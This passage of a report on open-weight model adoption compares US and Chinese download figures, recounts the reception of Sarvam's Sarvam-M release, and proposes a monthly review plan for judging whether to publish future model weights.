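If Lambert is right that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than comparable Chinese ones, a trailing American model could attract more users than its scores suggest. We can partly test this with Lambert and Brand's download figures.

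| Size class | Model | Country | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–250 billion weights | gpt-oss 120B | United States | 2.7 million | 6.5 million |
| 100–250 billion | Nemotron Super 120B | United States | 3.1 million | 5.2 million |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen 3.5 122B | China | 1.5 million | 3.2 million |
| 100–250 billion | MiniMax M2.1 | China | 0.2 million | 0.3 million |
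| 10–50 billion | Nemotron Nano 3 | United States | 1.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen 3.5 35B | China | 5.0 million | 12.7 million |

In the larger class, the American models had 1.6 to 2 times as many downloads as Qwen after 60 days, but in the smaller class, Qwen had four times as many as Nvidia's model. The report gives no capability scores for these models, so they may not be equally good, and both American developers are unusually famous. Being Western did not stop Europe's share of new derived models from falling from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

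By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times in total, and American models 723 million times. In the summer, the investment firm Foundation Capital counted nine Chinese models among the ten most used on OpenRouter. Neither figure refutes Lambert, because he was comparing models of equal quality and Chinese developers had released more strong models. His observation is plausible for large models from well-known American companies, but an unknown American startup has little reason to count on the same advantage.

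The American models released in autumn 2026 will allow a better test. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in performance, so comparing the two would be useful if the comparison accounted for their sizes. It was still too early to judge in early December, when Muse Spark Open and Beam had been out for seven weeks and Ergo for four days. Muse Spark Open and Beam will reach 90 days in mid-January 2027, and Ergo will on March 1.

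### Sarvam-M

Sarvam, an Indian startup, released Sarvam-M on May 23, 2025. It had taken Mistral Small, a French open-weight model with 24 billion weights, and trained it further for ten Indian languages, mathematics and programming. The company had raised $53 million, according to *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025), and was one of the first startups chosen for the government's IndiaAI Mission.

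Two days later, Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures wrote that the model had been downloaded only 23 times. Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M* quotes him calling this "embarrassing" compared with Dia, a speech model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reports that he also argued nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model of this size.

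StartupTalky gives a different count for the first two days, 334, and reports several replies. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the model an "important stepping stone" towards India having its own AI. Aashay Sachdeva defended its performance by showing it answer questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam in Hindi. A supporter from the research group AI4Bharat argued that the real work was the process of building it. The software entrepreneur Sridhar Vembu said instant success was not necessary.

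DeepakNess, who tried the model and liked it, offered a more practical explanation in *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM*. He suggested that few people in India cared about language models yet, that most of those who did would never download weights, and that Sarvam had marketed the model badly.

The start was very slow by either count. The tenth-ranked model of this size in Lambert and Brand's data had about 79,000 downloads after a week, though that list contains only the most successful models and includes some from later, busier years. Despite all the press attention, the launch had hardly reached people who download weights. The count did not measure later use or use through a hosted service. NVIDIA, for example, began hosting Sarvam-M in July, and people who used it there would not have added to the count. The comparison with Dia was also weak evidence about quality, since a small speech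 model serves different users and runs on cheaper hardware.

In early 2026 Sarvam announced two larger models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B. According to a user's post on Medial, an Indian discussion site, Sarvam trained the smaller one on 16 trillion tokens. The company had gone from adapting a French model to training its own. This fits Raghavan's claim but does not show that publishing Sarvam-M's weights helped.

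Das also changed his mind about the company. *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI* (Gupta, 2026) quotes him as writing "I was wrong" that February, when he praised Sarvam's tools for speech and for reading text in images as the best available for Indian languages. This is consistent with his original complaint, since those tools offered something that other companies' products did not.

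### A review plan

A developer should write down what it expects before the release, because afterwards it can call almost any result a success. Four things are worth recording:

1. The intended users, by name if possible, the job each has for the model, and the best model they could use instead.
2. Three existing models of similar size, with their downloads after one, six and twelve months.
3. The expected cost of the release, including support.
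4. The results that would persuade the developer not to publish the next such model.

It should then save the figures every month, because Hugging Face's public download counts cover only the past 30 days, according to Longpre and colleagues. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes free tools that track downloads, tokens and relative adoption. The hub covered only 792 selected models at launch, so it may not include a minor release.

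| When | What to look at | What would count against the next release |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Whether outsiders can run the model, which providers offer it, and downloads, including repackaged copies, compared with the three similar models | None of the intended users has tried it, even after the developer has fixed faults and contacted them |
| Six months | Downloads in the latest month, derived models with their own users, returning customers at providers, and interviews with ten users | Nearly all the users say another open model would serve them equally well |
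| Twelve months | Papers that needed this model, methods that others reused, products still running on it, and the total cost | Nobody can name a study, product or saving that depended on the release, or the benefits are clearly smaller than the cost |

Low downloads in the first month are a reason to check the packaging and publicity, but they are too little evidence to stop publishing. The interviews at six months matter more than any of the counts, because they are the only way to find out what people would have used instead. The developer will mostly reach satisfied users, so it should also contact the intended users who chose another model and ask why.

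If other teams reused the methods but hardly anyone needed the weights, the developer can publish the next report without them.
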